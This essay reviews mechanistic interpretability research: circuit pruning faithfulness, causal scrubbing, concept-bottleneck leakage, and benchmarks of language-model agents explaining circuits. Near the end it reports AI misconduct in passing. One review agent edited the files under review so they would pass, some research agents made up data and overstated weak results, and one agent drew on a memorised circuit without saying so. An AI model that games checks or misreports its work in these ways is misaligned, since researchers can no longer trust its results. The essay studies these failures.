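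To test the effect of selection, Drori replaced the correct answers in the he-or-she task with nonsense, so that the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, so it typically gave the required word a probability above 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Size is therefore some evidence of whether the network uses a circuit, but a researcher who finds a 30-node circuit for an unfamiliar task can't tell from its size. The nonsense task may also be easier than it sounds, because there were only ten names and the network already represents their gender. The search only had to find some route from gender to two arbitrary words.

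The second sign was a missing attention pattern in one circuit for the real pronoun task. All of the circuit's attention nodes belong to a single head, which in the full network attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned network has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else, so an average over all the words carries the name's gender. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the network doesn't need to locate the name, although the full network does locate it.

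Third, some nodes changed roles. One node in an indirect-object circuit was negative for female names in the pruned network but positive for male names in the full one. In another circuit, a node's value at the end of a sentence separated questions from other sentences only after pruning. These circuits give the right answers but fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard of faithfulness, because their intermediate steps differ from the full network's.

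### The right answers by the wrong rule

The most worrying result concerns new prompts. In the simplified indirect-object task, a prompt such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" should continue with "her", to match the first name. Drori pruned the network using only prompts in which the two names have different genders. On these prompts, a circuit can also get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name:

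| First name | Second name | Correct rule: match the first name | Wrong rule: avoid the second name's pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rita | Leo | her | her |
| Leo | Rita | him | him |
| Rita | Mia | her | him |
| Leo | Peter | him | her |

The full network gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% when the two names had different genders and 81% when they had the same gender, so it can't be relying mainly on the wrong rule. Drori pruned the network 100 times from different random starting values, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits apparently implemented the wrong rule, because they gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero when both names had the same gender.

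The choice of prompts partly explains this result. Adding prompts with two names of the same gender would probably have excluded these circuits, but researchers would know to add them only if they had already thought of the wrong rule. The 100 runs also shared settings that Drori had tuned in a single search, so they are not fully independent.

Drori's pruning set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues' set them to their averages. Drori used zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have given more faithful ones, though with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues' published circuits for closing strings and counting brackets may therefore not have the same faults.

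Drori also limited the conclusion to the pruning method. The results aren't evidence against weight-sparse training itself, because a network can have a small, clear circuit that pruning fails to find.

### How layer normalisation hides missing parts

Part of the problem comes from the layer normalisation just before the network computes its logits. Leaving out some details, this step divides the residual stream by its overall size:

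signal after division = signal / √(signal² + everything else²)

Suppose forty nodes each add 0.1 towards the right answer, making a signal of 4, and everything else in the stream has size 8. Pruning keeps five of the forty nodes and shrinks the rest of the stream from 8 to 1.

| | Full network | Pruned network | Pruned network with the original divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
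| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Divisor | 8.9 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Signal after division | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The five nodes supply only an eighth of the signal, but after normalisation they seem to supply all of it. Drori confirmed that the stream shrinks after pruning, then repeated the pruning with the divisors saved from the full network, as in the last column. The resulting circuits were much larger at any given loss.

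This correction is sensible, but it only partly solved the problem. The new circuits for the indirect-object task did better on names of the same gender in the larger of two sparse networks. Drori was surprised that they did worse in the smaller one.

### What the original circuits still have in their favour

Gao and colleagues considered whether fixing nodes at their averages could make a circuit look better than it is, and argued that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That argument is good when nodes are picked at random. But a pruning program compares an enormous number of combinations and keeps the one with the lowest loss, so it will tend to find the rare combinations that help.

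Some of the evidence doesn't depend on pruning, such as the prediction of errors on long nested lists and the test of the constant query in the string-closing circuit. These tests support two particular explanations better than a low loss after pruning could. The finding that sparse circuits are about 16 times smaller has no support independent of pruning, because the circuits on both sides of the comparison were found by pruning.

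Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because the programs that prune them don't directly search for a low loss, but adds that someone should check this.

### Random and adversarial ablation

Researchers working on parameter decomposition have seen similar failures when pruning their own graphs. One of them suggested in a comment on Drori's post that researchers remove many different subsets of what lies outside the circuit, rather than all of it at once, and require the answer to stay right each time.

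In the example with Y and Z, suppose that the test leaves a share r of neuron Z in place:

score = Y − r × Z

For a female name, the score is 1 when r is 0, 0.5 when r is 0.5, and 0 when r is 1. A circuit containing only Y passes if the test always removes Z completely, but not if r varies. According to the commenter, varying r should also make it unnecessary to save the divisors for layer normalisation, partly because the stream often stays close to its normal size when much of the network is still present.

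Randomly choosing which nodes outside the circuit to keep can miss rare combinations that make the circuit fail. If it fails only when ten particular outside nodes are all kept, and each is kept independently with probability one half, a random trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the failure. An adversarial test uses optimisation to search for the most damaging combination.

But an adversary that is too powerful can also make a good circuit fail. Suppose that 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add 0.01 or −0.01 to the score at random. Together they mostly cancel out, typically adding up to about 0.3 in either direction. If an adversary removes the positive ones for each prompt, the rest add up to about −5, which is enough to overturn a correct answer. Researchers therefore make the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't exploit the noise in each one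 separately. They still have to decide how long it can search, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that a longer search can make a decomposition fail completely.

These methods test whether a set of nodes is enough, but not whether the descriptions of those nodes are correct. If someone called Y a detector of plural nouns, the results would not change. The methods might also miss the wrong rule in Drori's indirect-object task. When the names have different genders, both rules favour the same pronoun, so restoring parts of the full network may not change the answer.

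### Causal scrubbing

To test descriptions as well as components, researchers can use causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of calculations and matches each one to a part of the network. A program then makes all the swaps that the hypothesis implies are harmless, not just one at a time:

1. Choose an input and start at the output.
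2. For each part that matters according to the hypothesis, pick a random input for which that part should have the same value.
3. Work backwards and do the same for the parts that feed into it, using the new input as the reference.
4. Give every part that supposedly doesn't matter its activation from a random input.
5. Run the network with these activations, repeat many times, and compare its average performance with normal.

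In one of Redwood Research's examples, a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is above 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their results, and part C is irrelevant. Suppose that the original input is (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is yes, so D needs another input with the answer yes, such as (8, 0, 4). For that input, A should be yes and B should be no. The program might pick these inputs:

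| Part | Supposed calculation | Value needed | Random input with that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is the first number above 3? | Yes | (5, 2, 9) |
| B | Is the second number above 3? | No | (7, 1, 6) |
| C | Nothing relevant | Any | (2, 6, 1) |

If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs yes. If A instead checks whether the first number is above 5, its activation for (5, 2, 9) means no, and the network wrongly outputs no. The hypothesis also implies that A does not depend on the second and third numbers, so the full procedure also replaces those numbers in A's input.

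Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two partial versions of the researchers' explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the network's performance, but the full explanation preserved only 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to be wrong.

The method gave an even worse result for induction heads, a well-known mechanism. The simplest account of them preserved only 35% of performance in a two-layer language model. The score rose to 86% after the researchers allowed for extra paths, including a comparison of three consecutive tokens instead of one. The usual description therefore leaves out part of what these heads compute.

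### What causal scrubbing misses

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between features that always occur together in the data. In Drori's pruning prompts, the first name is female exactly when the second is male. If someone describes a node as detecting a male second name when it really detects a female first name, the swaps are the same and the description passes. The test could catch the mistake only if the hypothesis also specified which name the node reads, because the program would then replace the other name.

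The method also requires values to match exactly, so it works badly for continuous quantities. The bracket-counting channel in Gao and colleagues' network holds an average, and few prompts may share exactly the same average. If no other prompt matches, the program can only replace an activation with itself, which tests nothing.

Averaging over prompts can hide errors too. If a network is right on 80 of 100 prompts, and the swaps correct ten mistakes but cause ten new ones, average performance doesn't change. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt would reveal the twenty changed answers. Redwood Research also suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to make its score as low as possible, so that a hypothesis can't pass by omitting parts that work against it.

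Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Swapping values they considered equivalent worked on only some tasks. Replacing irrelevant nodes with activations from random text was also much harder than replacing them with averages.

Few researchers have adopted it. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later said this was because it takes some work to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field care too little about whether their explanations are faithful. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and he stopped working on interpretability partly because of these results. He now recommends judging such methods by how well they perform on practical tasks.

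Explanations of small networks have done better. Another researcher reported that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well, and entrants used similar tests to confirm their solutions to Casper's two challenges. So the low scores elsewhere don't simply mean that no explanation could pass.

An intermediate score is harder to interpret. Geiger (2025) places causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis within one theory, which treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. But a score of 86% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly inaccurate on all inputs or completely wrong on some, and the difference matters to someone looking for rare failures.

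### Named variables with hidden contents

Some designs avoid the search for a circuit by naming the variables in advance. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, one network takes an image and outputs a number for each of several concepts that people have chosen. A second network makes the decision using only those numbers, so there is no need to prune the network. If the task is to identify a bird's species from a photograph, the concepts might include "white belly" and "hooked bill".

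But the numbers can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the value for "white belly" is usually about 0.91 for gulls and 0.97 for terns. Both values mean yes, so anyone checking the concept would find it accurate. The second network can still use the difference to tell a gull from a tern, and a person reading the explanation would think it had relied on belly color.

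In an extreme case from 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model of handwritten digits only two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. The model could still tell odd digits from even ones better than chance on images that contained neither digit. The correct value of both concepts was "no" for every one of these images, so the information about odd and even must have been in the exact values the model gave them.

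In 2025 Enrico Parisini and colleagues introduced two measures of leakage and found that they strongly predicted how models behave when someone changes the concept values. They found substantial leakage in every setting they tested for concept embedding models, a popular variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between gulls and terns, though it usually reduces accuracy. Some leakage could still remain. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, and if both networks train together, some incorrect combinations could become a code for the species. Researchers can test for this by correcting a concept's value and checking whether the decision changes as the concept's name implies.

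### Whether design removes the problem

A network can be designed so that its explanation is certain to include the right parts. In concept bottleneck models, the explanation includes every step after the named variables appear, and in Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs, it covers the entire network. Neither design establishes what each variable means. Transformer Programs leave the variables without meaningful names, and concept bottleneck models give them names that may be wrong.

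In a weight-sparse network, a program still has to choose a circuit and someone has to describe it, but both the choice and the description are easier to check. For the string-closing circuit, a person or a program could examine one by one the 32 connections that the explanation leaves out, and restore them in different combinations. In a dense network, the same components would have thousands of connections.

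Sparse networks' smaller circuits are an advantage only if they remain smaller under a stricter test. Drori proposed finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning program to meet it, and repeating the comparison with dense networks. If most of the 16-fold difference in circuit size disappears, sparse training may mainly make it easier for a search to construct small circuits that the network doesn't use.

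## Whether agents find proposing or testing harder

Casper called proposing hypotheses the hard half of mechanistic interpretability and testing them the easy half. Language model agents now attempt both, and in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their agents usually proposed reasonable hypotheses but had most of their trouble testing them.

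### Networks that follow a known program

Researchers know the programs behind Tracr's networks, so they can score an agent's explanations of them. But most of the weights in these networks are zero, and no features are in superposition. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to follow the programs, which gives weights that look much more like those of ordinary networks.

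One of the programs outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

fraction = average of is_x over all positions so far

For the input (c, x, a), the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. Gupta and colleagues assigned the first line to an MLP in the first layer and the second line to an attention head in the second layer. They then trained the network with three penalties:

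1. The network pays a penalty for wrong answers, as in ordinary training.
2. It pays a penalty if swapping an assigned component's activation doesn't have the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program. With is_x taken from (x, x, c), the program's output for (c, x, a) changes to 1, 1, 2/3. The network must give the same output when its MLP's activations come from (x, x, c).
3. It pays a penalty if swapping the activation of any other component changes the output.

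The second penalty rules out a network that ignores the MLP and counts the tokens some other way, because such a network would still output 0, 1/2, 1/3 after the first kind of swap. Geiger and colleagues had introduced that penalty earlier. Gupta and colleagues added the third because they found that components without an assigned role could otherwise perform part of the computation. They trained their 16 main networks until every swap on held-out inputs had the right effect.

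Gupta and colleagues built the collection to score programs that find circuits. It now has 86 networks. One follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit, and the rest follow small programs, 26 of which GPT-4 wrote. In their tests, ACDC and attribution patching with averaged sensitivities did well, while plain attribution patching did badly.

Khan and colleagues turned 84 of these networks into AgenticInterpBench, which tests whether agents can explain a circuit's components rather than locate them. They left out the indirect-object task because agents might remember the published answer. They described the role of each of the 163 components and gave it one of five tags. An MLP can be an indicator, which detects a property of a token; a mapper, which transforms a value; or a combiner, which merges several signals. An attention head can be an aggregator, which summarises many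 positions, or a router, which moves content from one position to another. The agent receives the list of the circuit's components and five input-output examples, but no description of the task.

### One component through the loop

Khan and colleagues' agent is called HYVE, for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain", and it works on one component at a time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, it went through these steps for the MLP in the fraction network:

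1. **Observe.** The agent wrote and ran code to compare the MLP's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the outputs for other tokens differed from each other by only 0.04 to 0.07.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposed that the MLP detects whether a token is "x" and writes the same signal at every position.
3. **Validate.** It replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another token, and then did the reverse. The two swaps produced about 97% and 99% of the effect that the hypothesis predicted.

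The agent accepted the hypothesis, which is correct. When a test fails or gives an unclear result, the agent returns to the second step with a note of what it has ruled out. It can try up to three hypotheses in total. After the last component, it assigns the tags and describes the whole task.

The attention head in the same network was harder. It computes the running fraction by attending equally to all earlier positions. One description was right that the head computes this fraction but wrong that it attends mostly to earlier "x" tokens. For (c, x, a), an equal average of is_x gives the correct 1/3, whereas attending only to the "x" would give 1. One plan for testing the head was to replace its output with an average and check whether the fractions got worse. They would get worse whichever tokens the head attends to, so the experiment could show that the head matters but could not reveal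 the mistake.

### How the agents scored

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models. The first four rows of the table are percentages, and the last two are average ratings out of 2 for a sample of 17 components.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| Marks for role descriptions | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
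| Correct task descriptions | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code that ran without error | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |
| Hypothesis follows from observation | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan would test the hypothesis | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent knows which components are MLPs and which are heads, and can guess many tags from that alone. If it called all 120 MLPs mappers and all 43 heads aggregators, it would get 104 of the 163 tags right (64%) without looking at the network. Claude got 79%, only 15 points more.

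The task descriptions aren't strong evidence of mechanistic understanding either, because an agent can often guess the task from the five examples. HYVE's instructions even tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. The role descriptions are the most informative result. The best agents earned less than 60% of the marks on these, with half marks given for a partly correct description. Two language models graded each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. These grades agreed well with human grades on the sample of 17 components.

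When testing hypotheses, GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans more often left part of the hypothesis untested. Many of the coding errors were ordinary, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, or positions off by one because of the marker that starts each text. Better tools and better coding should reduce these errors. A badly planned experiment is more dangerous, because it can run without errors and appear to confirm a false hypothesis.

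Khan and colleagues tested how much each stage contributed by removing the observation stage in one experiment and the testing stage in another. Without testing, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Without observation, the share fell most for Claude, by 18 points.

They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HYVE's fixed stages. It used the same language model as HYVE and got the same share of task descriptions right, about 77%. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 tasks. In another 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the last 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Without fixed stages, the agent often skipped the test, and a score based on the final answer doesn't penalise that.

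### Whether testing is the main obstacle

Khan and colleagues conclude that reliable validation remains the key obstacle. They think proposing is easier mainly because about 94% of the three stronger models' hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed. But a hypothesis can follow from an observation and still be wrong, and one that merely restated the observation would receive the top rating. The ratings are also limited because one of the researchers made them all, on 17 components.

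The experiment without testing gives better evidence of whether the hypotheses were true. There, the agent's first hypothesis went straight into the final description, and the three stronger models earned 45–53% of the marks, so their first guesses were often wrong or incomplete, even if they fitted the evidence. Adding HYVE's tests raised these scores by at most 7 points. A better tester would reject more wrong guesses, but this would help only if the agent then proposed the right one, and the study doesn't measure how often it would.

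The ratings of test plans are even less certain, because the two people who scored them had an agreement of only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The networks also make proposing unusually easy. Their circuits have two components on average and ten at most, and somebody else has already located the circuits. Gupta and colleagues trained each component to carry out roughly one line of a short program. Casper was worried about large networks, where the right program might be long or hard to imagine, and we can't infer from AgenticInterpBench how agents would do on those.

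It does count against the other half of his claim, since agents struggled to test hypotheses even about tiny networks. Imprecise hypotheses are a likely reason, and may account for much of the difficulty. Causal scrubbing, the test Casper had in mind, starts from a precise hypothesis, but HYVE's hypotheses are English sentences, so the agent has to decide what each one implies and find an experiment that would come out differently if it were false. If the agent wrote its hypothesis as a program instead, the swaps that Gupta and colleagues used in training could test it automatically.

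Setting rival hypotheses against each other, as Barez proposed, is another way to sharpen experiments. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that does this for single features of ordinary language models by proposing several explanations and writing prompts to test them. In the fraction network, a rival hypothesis that the attention head attends to all tokens equally would have been a reason to look at the attention pattern.

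### An addition circuit in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on an ordinary language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B. They picked ten components from a circuit that Mamidanna and colleagues had located in 2025, which adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Five are attention heads that carry the numbers to the last token, and one is an MLP that the model needs for full accuracy. The other four are traps, because their outputs point towards the right answer but removing any one of them hardly changes what the model does.

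| Role descriptions | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, but here it often mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components from one circuit are a small sample, but an agent's score on networks that follow short programs may poorly predict its performance on ordinary ones.

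Claude's work on one head shows how testing can help with proposing. The head attends mainly to C, the third number, and Claude first proposed that it was the main carrier of C. Removing the head didn't lower accuracy, so Claude rejected the idea. That result was also Claude's only reason to propose that the head was a backup for two others. If it was a backup, removing it should have an effect only when the other two are missing, and the next experiment showed such an effect. In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, removing the other two heads lowers accuracy to 41%, and removing all three lowers it to 12%.

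### Agents that already know the answer

Comparing an agent's explanations with those published by people seems a natural way to evaluate it on ordinary networks. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.1, reads the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It made about 14 tool calls per component. For comparison, they gave the same language model a fixed set of results and had it write an explanation in a single pass.

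The single pass did about as well as the agent. *Automating interpretability with agents* similarly reports that, for features of Gemma 2, an agent that could test and refine its hypotheses only matched the scores of EleutherAI's standard method. Human experts scored lower than both. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which current mechanistic tools gave interpretability agents no clear gains.

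The agents' experiments may add little, or the scores may fail to detect what they add. The experts' low scores make the second explanation plausible. Haklay and colleagues lean towards it because their agent often wrote sensible new prompts to check whether a hypothesis generalised, which comparing final answers doesn't measure. They also found the published answers to be an unreliable standard. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

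Memorisation is a more serious problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed particular attention heads and their roles. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. For a different circuit, it could guess an algorithm much like the published one. An agent that remembers or guesses a published hypothesis will appear good at proposing hypotheses. This is hard to avoid because people have explained only a handful of circuits.

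To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its explanations of the indirect-object circuit got much worse once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it used the evidence. Below that level, the shuffled results made little difference, perhaps because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because it could still detect the pattern.

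They then proposed an evaluation that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. For each pair of heads, Haklay and colleagues exchanged the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately the weights that determine what they copy. The average change in output is the distance between the two heads. If the agent has grouped the heads correctly, each head should be closer to its own group than to any other:

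score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a head's average distance from the rest of its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.75. On five of the circuits, the published groupings had average scores between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings had clearly negative scores. The agent's scores were mostly between those of the published and random groupings.

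This avoids using memorised answers as the standard, but it evaluates only the grouping. If the agent swapped the descriptions of two groups, the score would stay the same. A program could even score well by grouping the heads directly from the distances, without proposing any hypothesis. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### When the results contradict the conclusion

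*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by agents and 10 by people. The reviewer was also an agent, MechEvalAgent, which runs the code as well as reading the reports. It checks whether the conclusions match the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings extend to new models or data.

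More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Many of these failures came from missing packages or broken code, which people's projects had too. We learn more about testing from the cases where an experiment ran but the agent drew the wrong conclusion. One agent repeated the indirect-object study and reported strong support for the hypothesis, but its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. Another agent presented a circuit as important although ablating it did less damage than ablating random components.

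In the indirect-object case, the agent didn't have to propose a hypothesis because it was testing a published one. It ran the test but then failed to accept that the result was evidence against the hypothesis.

Agents can help catch such errors. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and 51 that they missed. When it couldn't run the code, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%. The comparison is weakened because the human reviewers were three of the study's authors and only one of them reviewed each project. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass. Tan, one of the researchers, argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is partly automated too, but says the tools for evaluating the evaluators don't exist yet.

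In the same talk, Tan called mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and many claims can be tested causally. This is compatible with the failures his group found, because even when results are easy to collect, someone still has to choose the right experiment and be willing to believe the result.

Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, describes its own agents as biased towards optimism in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025). Some made up data when a bug blocked the real experiment, called weak results meaningful, or accepted 100% accuracy that came from an error. Research has no equivalent of the tests that show whether software works, so people had to check the agents' results, and their time became the bottleneck. Goodfire was more positive about proposing. Its agents suggested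 surprisingly good follow-up experiments, and one found a feature in a genomics model that human researchers had already picked out. These are the company's impressions of the 2025 models it used, not measurements, but they fit what Bai and colleagues found.

### A system that also chooses the questions

The most ambitious of these systems, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), starts from a broad topic instead of a circuit that people have already found. It divides the work among four agents, which generate hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide what to revise. It draws on a database of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a library of 32 methods, each with code and notes on how it tends to fail.

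To evaluate its experiments, the researchers gave it the main claims of 16 recent papers but not the papers themselves, and had it test them. Human experts rated the work on four criteria:

| Criterion | Rating |
|---|---|
| Running the experiments | 92% |
| Use of data | 87% |
| Analysis of results | 87% |
| Design of the experiments | 83% |

These ratings are roughly 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code's, so good instructions and a library of methods seem to help with testing. Design got the lowest rating, which is consistent with running an experiment being easier than choosing one. But all 16 claims came from published papers and are probably true, which gives an advantage to an agent that tends to confirm whatever it is told. Mixing in false claims would show whether the system can reject them.

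The evaluation of Mechanist's hypotheses is much weaker because it doesn't measure whether they are true. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored them for novelty, impact and testability, and Mechanist did better than Claude Code.

One of Mechanist's own discoveries shows why that matters. The system studied prompts that mention someone's false belief, such as James thinking the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" when asked where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, Mechanist found three attention heads that matter for the first kind of question. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on it from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the second kind to 100%. Mechanist concluded that the model uses these heads for its own beliefs rather than for those it attributes to others.

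The ablation is good evidence that the heads matter, but the results also fit another hypothesis, that the heads stop the model from repeating any place the prompt mentions. Without them, the model would answer "Los Angeles" to both questions, which is wrong for the first and right for the second. A prompt that mentions Los Angeles without saying what anyone believes would help distinguish the two hypotheses. The hard part here is thinking of the rival explanation, which is as much a matter of proposing as of testing.

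### Separating the two bottlenecks

Because agents use tests to improve their proposals, and need rival proposals to design good tests, a single score for the finished explanation can't show which half is holding them back. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose that a share p of an agent's proposals is correct, and that its tests accept a share t of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

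share of accepted hypotheses that are correct = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

With t at 90%, this gives:

| Correct proposals | Tests accept 30% of wrong ones | Tests accept 10% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |

Tests that work well enough in the first row are nearly useless in the second. If good hypotheses are rarer in large networks, agents will need much stricter tests there, so testing would become harder along with proposing.

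Researchers could measure these quantities separately on the InterpBench networks, whose correct answers they know. To isolate testing, they could give an agent a mixture of true descriptions and plausible false ones, such as that a head attends mostly to "x" tokens, and count how often it accepts each kind. To isolate proposing, they could have the agent write its hypotheses as programs, test them automatically with swaps, and count how many it needs before one passes. Repeating this with longer programs would show whether proposing gets harder as quickly as Casper expected.

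The same measurements could show what designing a network for interpretability contributes. Gupta and colleagues' training method could produce a weight-sparse network and a dense one that follow the same program, and the same agent could work on both. The design helps with proposing if the agent needs fewer proposals for the sparse network, and with testing if it accepts fewer false descriptions of it. The method would make even the dense network tidier than an ordinary one, since it forces each step of the program into an assigned component. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the comparison on a sparse and a dense network trained only to predict text, such as Drori's pair. Nobody knows the correct descriptions for those networks, but researchers could still check whether the agent accepts deliberately false ones.

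## Whether readable networks can be large enough to matter

The sparse networks in Gao and colleagues' main comparison have fewer than 15 million nonzero weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model that is weak by current standards, has 175 billion weights. If networks have to stay tiny to be readable, explaining them won't matter unless the explanations carry over to larger models.

### What sparse weights cost

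Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense ones, both to train and to run. As an example of the scale involved, training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to OpenAI. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second. The table assumes that training achieves 40% of that rate and that an hour on one chip costs $2.

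| | Dense | Sparse, 100 times the compute | Sparse, 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 220,000 | 22 million | 220 million |
| Cost | $440,000 | $44 million | $440 million |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 22 hours | 3 months | 2.5 years |

A large company could probably afford a sparse network as capable as GPT-3, if the inefficiency of sparse networks doesn't get worse with size, which nobody has tested. But a sparse equivalent of a model that cost $500 million to train would cost $50 billion to $500 billion. Users would also pay more, since a reply that costs a tenth of a cent from a dense model would cost ten cents to a dollar from a sparse one.

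Much of the problem is that chips are built for dense matrices. The fastest circuits on an H100, called Tensor Cores, multiply matrices in blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 32,768 numbers contains about 33 nonzero ones, but the chip moves and multiplies all the zeros too. The chip's general-purpose cores can skip zeros, but they are about 16 times slower. Based on arithmetic alone, they should be faster overall when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found an advantage only below 1%, probably because fetching scattered weights from memory also takes time.

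Each training step requires three large matrix multiplications per layer: one to compute the layer's output, one to send the error signal back to earlier layers, and one to work out how to update the weights. Zero weights can speed up the first two but not the third, because any weight that is currently zero might need to become nonzero again. If all three multiplications took the same time and the first two became instantaneous, training would be only three times faster.

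Gao and colleagues think engineers can solve many, but not all, of these problems. A chip that could send any weight to any arithmetic unit would need extra wiring, which would take up space that a chip built for dense networks uses for arithmetic. They therefore expect sparse networks to stay less efficient than dense ones even on hardware designed for sparsity, and doubt that sparse networks will ever match the most capable models.

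Better hardware wouldn't solve the problem of keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Many neurons stop responding during training, and on harder tasks the networks still spread some concepts over several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider networks, with millions of channels instead of thousands, might fix this. But they also think a little superposition may be useful to a network, in which case more width might not remove it.

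### Linking a sparse network to a dense one

Since dense networks are so much cheaper, Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse network to explain a dense one that already existed. The two networks have the same number of layers, and a "bridge" connects them before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Training adjusts the sparse network and the bridges to meet four goals:

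1. The sparse network predicts text well by itself.
2. Each translation is close to the activations that the other network really has.
3. If the dense network processes a text up to some layer and the sparse network finishes the job, the output matches the dense network's.
4. The output also matches if the sparse network starts and the dense one finishes.

A four-layer network has eight attention and MLP blocks, and each can come from either of the two networks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to mix them. Gao and colleagues trained only on mixtures that switch from one network to the other once.

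They then tested whether a change to one readable channel in the sparse network would have the expected effect in the dense one. For a channel that records the type of quotation mark, the calculation is

change in dense activations = s × (value for a single mark − value for a double mark) × bridge direction

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. If the channel is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the dense activations move by −2 times the bridge direction at full strength. This made the dense network much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark.

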